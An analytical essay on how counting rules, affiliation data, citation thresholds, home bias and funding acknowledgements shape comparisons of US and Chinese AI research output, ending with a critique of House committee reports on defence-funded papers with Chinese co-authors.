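In WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, Will Knight counted the NeurIPS papers that listed both American and Chinese institutions. Knight used Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to write a script that searched the author field of every paper, and then checked as many results as possible by hand. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7%) listed both, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024.

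Whole counting gives China and the United States one credit each for each US-China paper, and dividing the credit by country gives them equal fractions, so neither method changes the gap between them. Dividing it by institution or author can widen or narrow the gap, but by less than one credit per paper. The treatment of US-China papers could therefore shift the gap at NeurIPS 2025 by at most 2.7% of all papers.

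The effect could be slightly larger in the ICLR chart, because it starts from institution credits. Suppose 2.7% of ICLR papers, about 143, were US-China papers, each with three Chinese institutions and one American, like the invented paper. They would add 2.3 points to China's lead when each institution counts once and 1.3 points under fractional counting, a difference that explains about one of the twelve points that disappeared. Even if Knight's script missed half of the joint papers, they would explain only about two. Most of the change must come from papers that Chinese institutions wrote with each other or with third countries.

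Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that US-China pairings made up about 12.4% of collaborative links between countries. The denominator excludes papers with authors in only one country, so this figure doesn't contradict the much lower 2.7%.

### Participation or contribution

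Bibliometricians, who study publication statistics, have argued about whole and fractional counting for decades. Waltman observes that one can defend both by saying that whole counting measures participation and fractional counting measures contribution.

The argument for whole counting is that collaborators can share knowledge without dividing it. An American who works on a joint paper with three Chinese colleagues learns the whole method, not a quarter of it. *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* takes this view and treats a whole count as a measure of a country's access to knowledge. Singh and colleagues add that fractional counting hides the research networks between countries because it reduces the credit given to those that collaborate most.

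Waltman reports that critics of whole counting commonly object that the counts don't add up to the number of papers. A country can also raise its whole count by placing one author on each of many large foreign projects, and the country that did most of the work on a paper gets no more credit than the one that did the least.

Waltman and van Eck also object to using whole counting for citation averages. Papers with authors in several countries tend to attract more citations, and whole counting includes each of them several times. This makes fields with a lot of collaboration, and countries that specialise in them, look better than they should. They conclude that only fractional counting works properly for comparisons that adjust for differences between fields. The argument is strong for citations but has little bearing on a plain count of papers.

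One weakness of fractional counting is that it assumes equal contributions. In the invented paper, the American professor who may have planned the project gets the same fifth of the credit as a student who ran one experiment. First-author counting assumes that the first author contributed the most, but Waltman and van Eck point out that this fails in fields that list authors alphabetically. They also concede that the byline can't show who contributed more, even in their example of nine authors against one.

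Fractional counting by author seems the best of these methods for claims about which country carries out more AI research, because it follows people more closely than the others and isn't affected by mergers between universities. Whole counting is better for claims about how much of the world's AI research a country's scientists know firsthand. Counting each institution once suits neither claim. It is a reasonable way to rank universities, which is how Lopushanskyy's chart used it, but adding up the results by country favors the country whose papers list the most institutions.

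Waltman and van Eck cite Moed's earlier recommendation to publish several counts together because each gives different information. Lopushanskyy published three counts together for ICLR. The South China Morning Post reported all three, but its headline and opening used the one most favourable to China.

### Missing, outdated and double addresses

All of these methods depend on the database having the right address, and often it has none. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (2026) examines scientific papers that use open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In OpenAlex, the catalogue that Stanford HAI also uses, only 42.6% of the papers had a country for at least one author in their own records. The share was 34.6% for papers whose first or last author had a Chinese name.

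The researchers then used OpenAlex profiles to find where each first and last author was working in the year of publication. This raised the share of papers with a known country to 77.1% for all papers and 83.5% for those with a Chinese-name first or last author. So papers with Chinese-name authors were more likely than average to lack a country before this step, and less likely afterwards. Stanford HAI's ratio of Chinese to American papers depends on the assumption that both countries' papers lack addresses equally often. These results are a reason to doubt that assumption, but they don't disprove it, because many researchers with Chinese names work in the United States and elsewhere.

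Filling gaps from author profiles creates a different risk, because people move. If the analyst uses the latest employer, a paper from Beijing is counted as American once its author takes a job in California, as ResNet's first author did. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* limits this risk by using an author's last known institution only when none is available for the right year. That step raised the coverage of all papers by only about one percentage point, to 78.2%, so an analyst can leave it out to avoid the risk and lose very little coverage.

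AI World changed its source of affiliations for a related reason. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) took affiliations for NeurIPS 2025 from authors' registrations on OpenReview, the website where the conference handles submissions and reviews. For ICLR 2026, the team switched to the addresses printed in the papers, which it considers more robust. The printed address is the better record of where the authors did the work, but a difference between AI World's figures for the two conferences could now come from the change of source instead of from the research.

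Some researchers give two addresses, and both can be correct. Praas and colleagues noticed a growing number of authors at NeurIPS who combined a university post with a job at an AI company, and their count credits both employers. A second address in the same country affects only methods that count institutions, but one in another country can make a single-author paper count as an international collaboration. For that reason, *Multi-Affiliated Authors Behave Differently across Fields and Host Country Preferences* (2023) separates authors whose addresses are all in one country from those with addresses in different countries.

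Suppose the third author of the invented paper, who works at a Chinese university, also has a post at the American one that has no effect on the research. Fractional counting by author splits that author's one-fifth share in half, so China's credit falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the American credit rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the two countries tie. The whole count and the fractional counts by country and institution don't change, because the paper still has the same four institutions.

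In practice, the result may depend on how the database stores the record. Hung, whose figures come from OpenAlex, acknowledges that fractional counting doesn't settle how to credit a researcher with posts in both the United States and China, and that OpenAlex may not treat all such researchers alike. Some studies need an extra rule. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (2019) first assigns each author a home country, then counts any affiliation elsewhere as international. An analyst who kept only the home country would again give China the third author's whole fifth.

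Papers from companies with laboratories in several countries can also be credited to the wrong country. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* describes Microsoft Research Asia as based in China. But if the authors write only "Microsoft Research", as ResNet's did, software that looks up the location will probably return the American headquarters. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* warns about such mistakes, and its researchers corrected some institutions by hand. These mistakes tend to favour the United States, where most companies with large foreign AI laboratories have their headquarters.

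### Hong Kong and the mainland

Hong Kong had 7.7% in the viral ICLR chart. The South China Morning Post reports that some social media users added this to the mainland's 44% and concluded that China had more than half of the papers at the conference. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, a machine-written news summary, repeats the claim as fact.

The addition is sound, because the chart counts institutions and no institution appears in both groups. But the resulting 51.7% is a share of the top 50 institutions' credits, not of papers. More than half of the papers may well have had an author in mainland China or Hong Kong, since the mainland's 5,000 credits could easily represent 2,500 papers. The chart doesn't show whether they did, because it counts a paper with three Chinese institutions three times.

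With other methods, adding the totals for mainland China and Hong Kong gives the wrong answer. Sallan's data for ICLR 2025, for example, include a paper with authors in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States. Under whole counting, the mainland and Hong Kong get one credit each, but only one between them if the analyst treats them as one country. Adding the two published totals would count the paper twice.

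Under fractional counting by country, combining Hong Kong with mainland China can lower China's credit for a paper. If a paper has addresses in the mainland, Hong Kong and the United States, counting Hong Kong separately gives each a third, so the mainland and Hong Kong have two thirds between them. Counting them as one country gives China and the United States half each. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) describes the same effect with the United Kingdom, which the Web of Science database records as England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. If three of a paper's ten "countries" are parts of the United Kingdom, combining them raises every other country's credit from a tenth to an eighth.

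Fractional counting by institution or by author avoids this. The Beijing and Hong Kong authors get two thirds of the credit in total whether the analyst lists them together or separately, and readers who disagree about Hong Kong's status can add the shares themselves.

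## Selecting papers by venue and citations

A plain count gives the ResNet paper the same weight as a paper nobody ever cites. Analysts who want to compare the quality of national AI research therefore usually count only papers accepted by respected journals or conferences, or only the most cited papers. Selecting by venue relies on a few reviewers who decide within months, while selecting by citations relies on thousands of later authors and can take years. In recent AI data, both methods tend to shrink or reverse China's lead over the United States.

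### Journals and conferences

Stanford HAI reports that journals published 62.8% of AI papers in 2024 and that conferences published 23.8%, down from 36.6% in 2013. The counts in the accompanying chart work out to a similar 24% for conferences but only 48% for journals. The chart is probably more accurate, because the written figures leave only 13.4% for everything else, and preprint repositories alone hold 24%. Some of those preprints will be reclassified as journal or conference papers once the database records where they were published.

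Journals publish more AI papers than conferences do, but machine-learning researchers send much of their best work to a few conferences, which account for a small share of all AI publications. The 4,497 papers that WIRED counted at NeurIPS 2024 were about 7% of that year's AI conference papers and less than 2% of all AI publications. Counting only conference papers is therefore a weak filter for quality, and analysts who want a better one have to name specific conferences.

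Counting only journal articles can give very different results from a current count of all papers. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) uses Science Citation Index Expanded, which covers journals. The United States has an author on 1,066 of the highly cited articles (45%) and China on 376 (16%). By first author, the shares are 35% and 12%, so the American lead is close to three to one under either rule. Older American papers probably account for part of that lead, since the ranking uses total citations up to 2022 and older papers have had longer to collect them.

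### Posters and talks at ICLR 2026

Conferences also rank the papers they accept. At ICLR, most authors present a poster, and only about 4% of papers earn a talk, known as an oral. AI World found that Chinese institutions had about 40% of the affiliations on poster papers at ICLR 2026 but 30% on oral papers. American institutions had roughly 30% on poster papers and 40% on oral papers.

On these figures, an American affiliation was about 1.8 times as likely as a Chinese one to be on an oral instead of a poster. Counting affiliations probably favours China, but it does so for both posters and orals, so the difference between the two groups is more reliable than either figure alone. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a ten-point difference is about three times the sampling error for a group of roughly 210 orals.

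The difference shows that the people who chose the orals preferred American papers more often, but it is harder to establish whether those papers were better. AI World thinks that people in the West underrate Chinese AI research, and if the selectors shared that tendency, the orals would understate the quality of Chinese papers. Citations to the same papers will offer a partial check in two or three years. The conference's awards add almost no evidence because they went to only three papers, two from American institutions and one from Europe.

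### From all citations to the top 100

According to Stanford HAI, Chinese AI publications received 20.6% of citations in 2024, European ones 19.5% and American ones 12.6%. China's lead over the United States is 1.6 to 1 in citations, compared with 2.4 to 1 in publications. The average American publication therefore drew about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one, assuming missing addresses affect both countries equally.

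A few papers receive a very large share of all citations, so an average can be a poor measure of the best work. Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, using whole counting.

| Year of publication | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 24 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 5 |

The American decline was steady, while the Chinese gain came almost entirely in 2024. That year's list also seems to contain many more international papers. The ten countries in the chart had 155 credits, up from 119 the year before, and Australia went from 2 to 14. Some of China's seven extra papers may be shared with other countries, in which case a fractional count would show a smaller rise.

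The five-paper lead is also fragile. The list covers about one publication in 2,600, and Stanford HAI warns that which papers make the list can change as citations accumulate. The 2024 papers have had the least time to be cited.

### Top-10% and top-1% thresholds

Most analysts choose a filter between counting all citations and counting only the top 100 papers. They rank a year's papers by citations and keep the top 10% or the top 1%. *A discussion of measuring the top-1% most-highly cited publications* (Wagner, Zhang and Leydesdorff, 2022) applies the 1% cutoff to all of science. In March 2021 the Web of Science journal indexes held 2,041,287 articles, reviews and letters from 2019, so the top 1% was the 20,413 most cited. The least cited of these had 38 citations.

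| 2019, all science | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 504,695 | 492,448 |
| Papers in the world's top 1% | 8,422 | 7,959 |
| Share of the world's top-1% papers | 41.3% | 39.0% |
| Share of the country's own papers in the top 1% | 1.67% | 1.62% |

A country can raise its share of the world's top papers, shown in the second-to-last row, just by publishing more papers of the same quality. Doing so doesn't change the rate in the last row, which would be 1% for a country whose papers did exactly as well as the world average. Wagner and colleagues used this rate to measure quality and found that China had passed the United States, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant.

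The number of citations a paper needs to count as highly cited depends heavily on its age. On the same day in 2021, a paper from 2019 needed 38 citations to be in the top 1% for its year, one from 2018 needed 67 and one from 2015 needed 140. Comparing papers only with others from the same year removes most of this effect, but rankings for the newest years still rest on few citations. Analysts can wait for more citations to accumulate. Dror Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* takes the top 10% of AI articles in OpenAlex and allows three years for citations. It shows that China had overtaken the United States by 2022 under whole counting, but it leaves out papers published after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

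The counting method can also change the top-1% result. The US National Science Board reported in 2020 that China was far behind the United States in the top 1%. Wagner and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to field normalisation, which adjusts for differences in how much researchers cite in each field. The Board's method divides each paper's citations by the average for its subfield. Wagner and colleagues object that a few hugely cited papers distort the average, and that the method assigns a paper to a field by its journal, which may publish work from several fields.

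David Campbell of Science-Metrix, the company whose method the Board used, replied that without normalisation, fields where everyone cites heavily will dominate the top 1%. This seems right, and it matters for countries because they specialise. In virology, for example, 1.65% of American papers reached the top 1%, compared with 0.94% of Chinese ones. Ranking papers within each field would address Campbell's objection without using averages. OpenAlex does this for the articles Poleg counts, although someone still has to decide which papers belong to the field of AI.

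The two results also conflict less than they seem to. The Board's figures end in 2016, and Wagner and colleagues also put the United States ahead until 2018. The two sources disagree about the size of the American lead, and only Wagner and colleagues' figures extend to the year when China caught up.

Papers with authors from two of China, the United States and the European Union reach the top 1% almost twice as often as papers with authors from only one, and the rate roughly doubles again with all three. The choice between whole and fractional counting therefore matters more for the top 1% than for a count of all papers.

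A percentile threshold also depends on which papers the database includes. If a database adds a million papers that nobody cites, its top 1% grows by 10,000 and papers with fewer citations qualify. A paper can therefore enter "the top 10% of AI papers" more easily under a broad definition of AI than under a narrow one.

### Home bias in citations to Chinese papers

Many of the citations behind these rankings come from the country that receives them. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy found that 62% of citations to China's top-10% papers from 2020 to 2022 came from Chinese scholars, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese researchers more likely to cite each other compared with global peers* (2024). The equivalent figure for the United States was 24%. NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026) reports that Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao studied 44 million publications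 and found that between 58% and 68% of citations to Chinese work came from other Chinese publications. This held even for breakthrough papers.

These percentages don't establish a bias, because a country that writes a quarter of the world's papers should supply about a quarter of everyone's citations. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, tried to separate size from preference. They took 3.75 million articles from 461 leading English-language journals, published between 2000 and 2021, and traced 202 million citations to them. They divided each paper among countries by its addresses and then calculated:

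home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − the country's share of world publications

The publication shares below follow from their other two figures, and the last column divides the first by the second.

| Country | Citations from home | Share of publications | Home bias in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 |
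| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | 15.5 |

Every country in the sample favours its own work, but China's home bias is by far the largest. It was the largest in 18 of 20 fields, including computer science but not space science or pharmacology. The bias was already 28.5 points in 2000 and has grown since. Distance and language don't explain it. Because China's exports have no comparable home bias, Qiu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the Chinese research system, though they didn't test any particular cause.

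They then reduced each country's home citations to the number that its size would predict. This works out to a simple discount:

adjusted citations = all citations × (1 − home bias)

China's citations fall by 42%, from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million, and the American total falls by 16%, from 81 million to about 68 million. China drops from second place to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. In citations per paper, it drops from 14th to 20th.

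The United States was far ahead before the adjustment, because these totals cover two decades and China published little in the first of them. China leads in current AI figures, and the adjustment would probably shrink that lead without reversing it. China has about 29% of AI publications with a known country. If 62% of citations to Chinese AI papers come from China, as in the Japanese figures for all of science, its home bias would be 33 points (62 minus 29), and the adjustment would cut its share of AI citations from 20.6% to 13.8%. The American share is 12.6% before any adjustment. If the figure were 68%, the highest in the NBER summary, China's share would also fall to 12.6%, and even a small discount for American home bias would leave China ahead.

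This calculation is rough because nobody seems to have measured home bias at the main AI conferences. The 461 journals don't include NeurIPS, ICLR or CVPR.

### Disputes over home bias

A country's home share can also be high because other countries cite its work too little. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) found that Chinese chemistry articles received half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries did. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports the same imbalance more generally. Chinese and American researchers both strongly prefer to cite domestic work, but Chinese researchers are far more inclined to cite American research than the reverse, and other countries cite China less than expected.

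The adjustment magnifies the effect of this kind of neglect. Suppose China writes 15% of the world's papers, and a group of its papers gets 60 citations from home and 40 from abroad. The adjusted total is 55. If foreigners cited the same papers 80 times, the adjusted total would be 101. Getting 40 foreign citations instead of 80 therefore lowers China's raw total by 29% but its adjusted total by 46%, even though Chinese researchers cite the papers 60 times in both cases.

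Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, dispute the finding itself. They built a network of about 45 million Web of Science publications from 1980 to 2025 and credited each one to its first author's country. They then randomly shuffled who cited whom ten times, keeping the years and each paper's number of references and citations the same. Dividing the real home share by the shuffled one gives a ratio that would be 1 if nobody favoured their own country. China's ratio was above 1 but falling, and it was lower than those of the United States, India, the United Kingdom and Germany.

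One study therefore finds that China's home bias is growing and the other that it is shrinking. Much of the disagreement arises because the first subtracts the country's share of world publications from its share of home citations, while the second divides the home citation share by the publication share. If a country goes from 2% of world publications and 30% home citations to 25% and 65%, its bias rises from 28 to 40 percentage points by subtraction, but the ratio falls from 15 to 2.6.

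A country's size affects both measures. Home citations can't exceed 100%, so a country with a quarter of the world's papers can never have a ratio above 4, and China's ratio had to fall a long way as its output grew. Deng and colleagues treat the decline as a sign that Chinese science is becoming more international, but the ratio alone can't establish that. Subtraction has the opposite weakness, because it makes the home bias of small countries look small. In the figures from *Paper tiger?*, Iran's home share is 15 times what its size predicts, but its bias in percentage points is little more than half of China's. Subtraction is the right choice for correcting a citation total, because it measures how many citations are in question.

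Even after dividing by publication share, China's ratio in the *Paper tiger?* figures is twice the American one. Timing may explain part of the remaining gap. A Chinese paper from 2008 collects many of its citations in later years, when China publishes much more, and a single publication share for 2000 to 2021 doesn't reflect this. The shuffling accounts for it. But Qiu and colleagues also ran regressions that compared citations within shorter periods, and China's home bias was still 27 to 32 points above other countries'.

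Some of the excess home citations may be deserved. Deng and colleagues note that when a country leads a field, much of the best work to cite is its own, and they concede that their shuffling doesn't control for this. But Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to go to papers on a related topic, which is good evidence that some of the excess is padding. This doesn't justify removing all of the excess, as the adjustment does, so the adjusted ranking is best read as a low estimate of China's standing.

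### The Australian technology tracker

The best-known ranking built on a citation threshold is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a security think tank in Canberra. ASPI collects journal and conference papers on each technology from the Web of Science and keeps the most-cited 10% from each publication year. A country's score is its total of these papers over five years, counted fractionally by author (ASPI, 2024).

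ASPI also rates the risk that one country will come to monopolise a technology. A "high" rating requires the leading country to have at least three times the score of the next country and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. If the leading country has 3.5 times the next country's score but only four of the top ten institutions, the rating is "low".

The current edition covers 2021 to 2025 and puts China ahead in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* on ASPI's own site, The Strategist. One of the three technologies in which China took the lead was natural language processing, where the United States had been narrowly ahead. It was also the AI field in which Murdick and colleagues found China still behind in 2020. Machine learning and advanced data analytics were added to the AI technologies with a high monopoly risk, doubling the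 total to four. The other two are probably computer vision and generative AI, which ASPI had rated high in The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025).

Fractional counting by author avoids the extra credits that raised China's share in the viral ICLR chart. Most changes to the counting rule would not reverse a threefold lead. Critics of the tracker mostly question whether citations measure quality and what a lead in cited papers means.

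Marina Zhang (2023), in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, argued that citation rankings don't measure research quality accurately and that including self-citations favours large organisations. She was writing about the first edition, but later work on home bias has strengthened her objection. The Japanese figure of 62% covers the same kind of paper that ASPI counts, and ASPI's published method doesn't adjust for home bias. Without home citations, some Chinese papers would drop out of the top 10% and papers from elsewhere would replace them. Nobody has published how many, so it's unclear whether China's lead in machine learning would still be threefold.

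Another weakness is that the current edition's five-year window includes papers from 2025. These have had so little time to be cited that one or two citations may determine whether a paper makes the top 10%. Poleg would leave out three of ASPI's five years.

Asia Times quotes Chinese commentators who call ASPI an anti-China think tank, funded partly by arms companies, that exaggerates China's lead to justify military cooperation against it. Even if they are right about the motive, they don't identify an error in the count. Their charge of exaggeration is more convincing against the word "monopoly". ASPI says the tracker measures research effort, not a country's current level in a technology, and presents it as an early sign of future capability. But anyone can read a published paper and use its methods, as competitors did with ResNet. The word also fits generative AI poorly. ASPI rated that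 technology at high risk of Chinese monopoly in December 2025, though the United States released 50 notable AI models that year and China 30.

### Work that companies don't publish

Papers and models give such different results partly because companies build the models and publish less about them. In Stanford HAI's data, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. In the list of the 100 most-cited papers, the industry total fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. That drop may overstate how far companies have cut back on publishing. Google alone had seven papers on the 2024 list, so the total of six must leave out papers that companies wrote with universities or other partners. Some of the decline could therefore reflect a move towards joint work.

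Other signs of secrecy are clearer. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest systems. Paper counts miss research that companies don't publish, whichever journals, conferences or citation thresholds are used. This probably lowers the American count more than the Chinese one, since companies write about a quarter of American AI publications and 18% of Chinese ones, and all three of those developers are American.

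Counting models captures some of this work, but the count is also selective. Stanford HAI cautions that Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models isn't a census. A model can be included because it is highly cited, so the count isn't fully independent of citation rankings. Models that get little attention abroad may be easier to miss. AI World complained in April 2026 that coverage of new releases from OpenAI and Anthropic had crowded out two strong Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4.

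The count also gives every model the same weight, which favours companies that release often. OpenAI had 19 models in 2025, more than a third of the American total. Alibaba had 11 and DeepSeek 4, but those numbers don't show which company was closer to the frontier. A company that replaced four specialised models with one better general model would lower its country's score.

It is unclear how Stanford HAI assigns models to countries. Its stated rule depends on where a model paper's authors work, but 45 of the 95 models were available to customers only through a company's interface, and such models may have no paper. Google's 12 models include the work of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Under the stated rule, one London author on a Gemini model's paper would be enough to credit the United Kingdom, yet the country has only one notable model for 2025. The count seems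 instead to follow the parent company's nationality. Applying the stated rule strictly could add up to 12 models to the British total and would leave the American total at 50.

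## Crediting work to the country that paid for it

An author's address doesn't show who paid for the research, and the money may come from another country. An analyst who wants to know what a government got for its research budget can instead credit each paper to its funders. The usual evidence is the funding acknowledgement, a sentence or two in which the authors name their funders and often give grant numbers.

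### From acknowledgement to country

*Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (Miao, Larivière and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 12.8 million journal articles and reviews published from 2009 to 2018 in the natural sciences, engineering and medicine. It started with the funders and grant numbers that Web of Science extracts from each paper, which gave about 757,000 different funder names to match to countries.

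About a third of the funders' names contained a country, as in "NSF of China". For another 58%, the researchers looked at the papers that thanked the funder and picked the country that appeared most often in the authors' addresses. For example, 98% of the papers that thank NERC have a British address, so NERC counts as British. The results matched one existing list of funders in 96% of cases and another in 92%. Many of the errors favoured the United States, because American researchers collaborate so widely that they can outnumber researchers from a small foreign funder's own country on the papers that thank it.

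About 10% of papers thank funders in more than one country, so the analyst also needs a rule for sharing the credit. Miao and colleagues use fractional counting by grant:

credit to a country = grants from that country ÷ all grants named on the paper

An agency named without a grant number counts as one grant. Suppose the invented paper, with three authors at Chinese universities and two at an American one, lists one grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), two from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and one from China's science ministry.

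| Method | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit to each funding country | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by country | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Divide by agency | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Divide by grant | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Divide by money, if the American grant was $600,000 and each Chinese grant $50,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last row comes closest to measuring who paid, but nobody can calculate it for millions of papers because no worldwide database of grant amounts exists. Miao and colleagues call the equal treatment of all grants a major caveat. Grants vary a lot in size. Stanford HAI found 22,364 AI-related US government grants between 2013 and 2024, with a median of $304,000 and an average of $710,000, so a minority of large grants must account for much of the money.

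### An earlier Chinese lead

China passed the United States in 2014 if papers are counted by funder, but became the largest producer of papers in Web of Science only in 2019 if they are counted by address. Most of that five-year difference probably reflects which papers each count covers rather than who funds whom. The funder count leaves out the social sciences and humanities, as well as every paper with no recorded funder. About 82% of Chinese papers name a funder, compared with about 66% of American ones, so leaving out papers without one removes a larger share of American papers.

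The supplement to the study gives enough figures to compare the two rules on the same papers, those with a recorded funder.

| Share of papers with a recorded funder | China, 2009 | United States, 2009 | China, 2018 | United States, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By authors' addresses, whole counting | 17% | 31% | 34% | 25% |
| By funder, fractional counting | 15% | 25% | just over 30% | 17% |

China leads in 2018 under both rules, and part of the remaining difference between their results comes from the switch to fractional counting. In the 2016 figures from Singh and colleagues, that switch reduced the United States' credit by 21% and China's by 9%. Applying the same reductions to the 2018 address shares gives about 31% for China and 20% for the United States. On this rough estimate, crediting funders instead of addresses lowers the American share by about three percentage points and hardly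 changes the Chinese share.

The American share falls because American papers are more likely to depend on foreign money. About 12% of papers with an American address list only foreign funders, compared with 4% of papers with a Chinese address. Among China's funded papers, 85% list only Chinese funders, so for most of them the funder and the address are in the same country.

The two rules may also give more similar results than they should, because the funder rule relies partly on authors' addresses. For nearly half of the funded papers, Miao and colleagues used those addresses to infer the country of at least one funder.

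China is the largest funder, but other countries depend more on money from the United States. If the United States stopped funding research that involves foreign scientists, an average of 17.5% of each country's papers would lose a funder, based on 2018 figures. If China did the same, the average would be slightly over 5%. A policymaker comparing the two countries' influence over foreign science would reach a very different conclusion from these figures than from the total number of papers each country funds.

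None of these are AI figures. The study covers science as a whole, has no separate category for AI and excludes conference papers.

### Missing statements, salaries and scholarships

About 39% of the papers that Miao and colleagues collected had no usable funding information. Some of those papers thanked a funder, but the database missed it. The researchers read around 100 papers from each country that the database listed as unfunded in 2018, and found a funding acknowledgement in roughly 20% of the Chinese papers and 11% of the American ones. Correcting this would raise China's share slightly.

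The number of papers counted as funded depends on the database. In a sample of 500 papers, Web of Science had funding information for 131 and Dimensions for only 51. A check of ten of the papers that only Web of Science listed as funded found that all ten thanked a funder. A count of funded papers based on Dimensions could therefore be far too low.

Company salaries are a bigger problem for AI. Authors seldom list their own employer as a funder, so papers written only by company staff, such as ResNet, are usually missing from counts by funder, and joint papers can be credited to the wrong country. Suppose four Microsoft employees in Beijing write a paper with one Tsinghua student who has a Chinese government grant, and the acknowledgement lists only that grant. China then gets all the funding credit, although Microsoft paid four of the five authors. Companies write a larger share of American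 AI papers than of Chinese ones, so leaving out salaries probably lowers the American total more.

Counting scholarships and personal awards as project money causes the opposite error. One 2025 paper on quantum physics acknowledges funding from the US Air Force's research office and the Pujiang Talent Program, a Shanghai city scheme that supported one author, a postdoctoral researcher. If those were the only two funders listed, a count by grant would credit half the paper to China, even if the Air Force had paid for the laboratory and everyone else's time. A student's living allowance would get the same weight.

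Authors may also name grants that contributed little to a paper, because they need to show results to the agencies that awarded them. An agency that compiles its achievements from acknowledgements will then list papers it barely supported. Each extra grant also reduces the share of credit given to the others. If the invented paper named one more Chinese grant, the American credit would fall from 0.25 to 0.2. Earlier studies found that Chinese papers tend to name more grants, which would favour China in a count by grant, but Miao and colleagues consider the size of this bias unclear.

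### Pentagon money and Chinese co-authors

In Washington, funding acknowledgements have become evidence in a dispute over research security. The main source is *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by Republican staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, written jointly with the House education committee. It identifies papers that acknowledged money from the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies and had at least one author at a Chinese institution, usually a university. The select committee repeated the exercise in *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) and, with the House intelligence committee, in *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (2025).

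| Report | Funder | Period | Papers with a Chinese co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CCP on the Quad* | Department of Defense | 2014–24 | 8,829 |
| *CCP on the Quad* | Intelligence agencies | 2014–24 | 185 |
| *CCP on the Quad* | National Science Foundation | 2014–24 | over 30,000 |
| *CCP on the Quad* | All federal agencies | 2014–24 | over 70,000 |
| *Fox in the Henhouse* | Department of Defense | June 2023–June 2025 | about 1,400 |
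| Energy Department report | Department of Energy | June 2023–June 2025 | about 4,350 |

The two largest figures come from searches of OpenAlex for papers with a Chinese address and a funder on a list of American agencies. This rule counts a paper if it has one such grant and one co-author with a Chinese address, whatever share of the work either represents. The 2025 count of 1,400 defence papers may well be too low, because it relied partly on Dimensions, which missed many funding acknowledgements in the test by Miao and colleagues.

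The committee has given different totals for that count. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* puts it at about 2,400 papers, a thousand more than the report does.

The committee concludes from these papers and a set of case studies that American taxpayers have been helping China's armed forces. It argues mainly that working on a project teaches participants practical skills that never appear in the published paper, and that a Chinese co-author can take those skills home, so collaboration gives China more than the public results do. One case study concerns an AI researcher who had received $30 million to $40 million in federal grants and also worked with Chinese institutions tied to the defence sector.

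The argument about skills is reasonable, and it would explain why a government might restrict joint work on explosives, for example. But the paper counts add little to it, because they don't measure what anyone learned or from whom. An American who works with a strong Chinese laboratory may learn more than the Chinese partner does.

The counts are also weak evidence that the research was sensitive. The committee describes the "vast majority" of the 8,829 defence-funded papers as advanced research on dual-use, critical or emerging technologies. Its chart sorts the papers into 16 strategic technologies, including 695 papers on AI and autonomy and 1,759 on biology and biotechnology. The 16 figures add up to all 8,829 papers, so the chart has no category for papers without strategic importance.

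The test for military links is similarly broad. *Fox in the Henhouse* reports that just over half of the papers had a partner in China's "defense research and industrial base". That term covers military universities and weapons laboratories, but also every university that China's defence-industry regulator helps to supervise. About 60 universities are in this last group, including Tsinghua and Peking University, two of China's leading AI institutions. A paper written with a Tsinghua computer scientist therefore counts as defence-linked whatever its subject. The committee defines the term this broadly because Chinese policy requires civilian research to serve the armed forces where it can. That policy may justify caution towards a whole university, but it doesn't show that a particular paper helped the military.

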